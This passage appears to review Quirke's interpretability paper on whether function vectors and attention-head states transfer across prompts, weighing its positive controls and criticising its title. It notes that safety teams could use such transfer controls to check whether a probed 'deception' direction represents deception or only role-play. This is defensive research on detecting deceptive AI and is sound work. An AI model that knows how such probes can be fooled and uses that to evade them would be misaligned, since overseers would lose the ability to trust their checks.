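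How much the failed transfers prove depends on Quirke's positive controls, which had mixed results. Injecting a function vector into a prompt that left the task open raised success from 27% to 80%, but the same vector had no effect when the prompt contained an explicit instruction to do something else. The heads were tested under this harder condition. In a tiny model trained for the purpose, the procedure overrode an explicit instruction, though only one of three training runs had formed a compact state that the procedure could move. The full set of transfer controls also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

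Quirke writes that the experiments do not prove that a portable state is absent. The control is useful for safety teams because a direction fitted on role-played deception might pass an ablation, a probe and a repair on role-play prompts and still represent only the role-play. Applying the direction in a different kind of conversation, and comparing it with a vector from honest role-play, would show whether it represents deception as well.

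The text of Quirke's paper doesn't overclaim, but its title comes close. "Not transferable" describes a property of the heads, while the experiments show only that these attempts to transfer their contents failed, so citing the title alone would overstate Quirke's claim.
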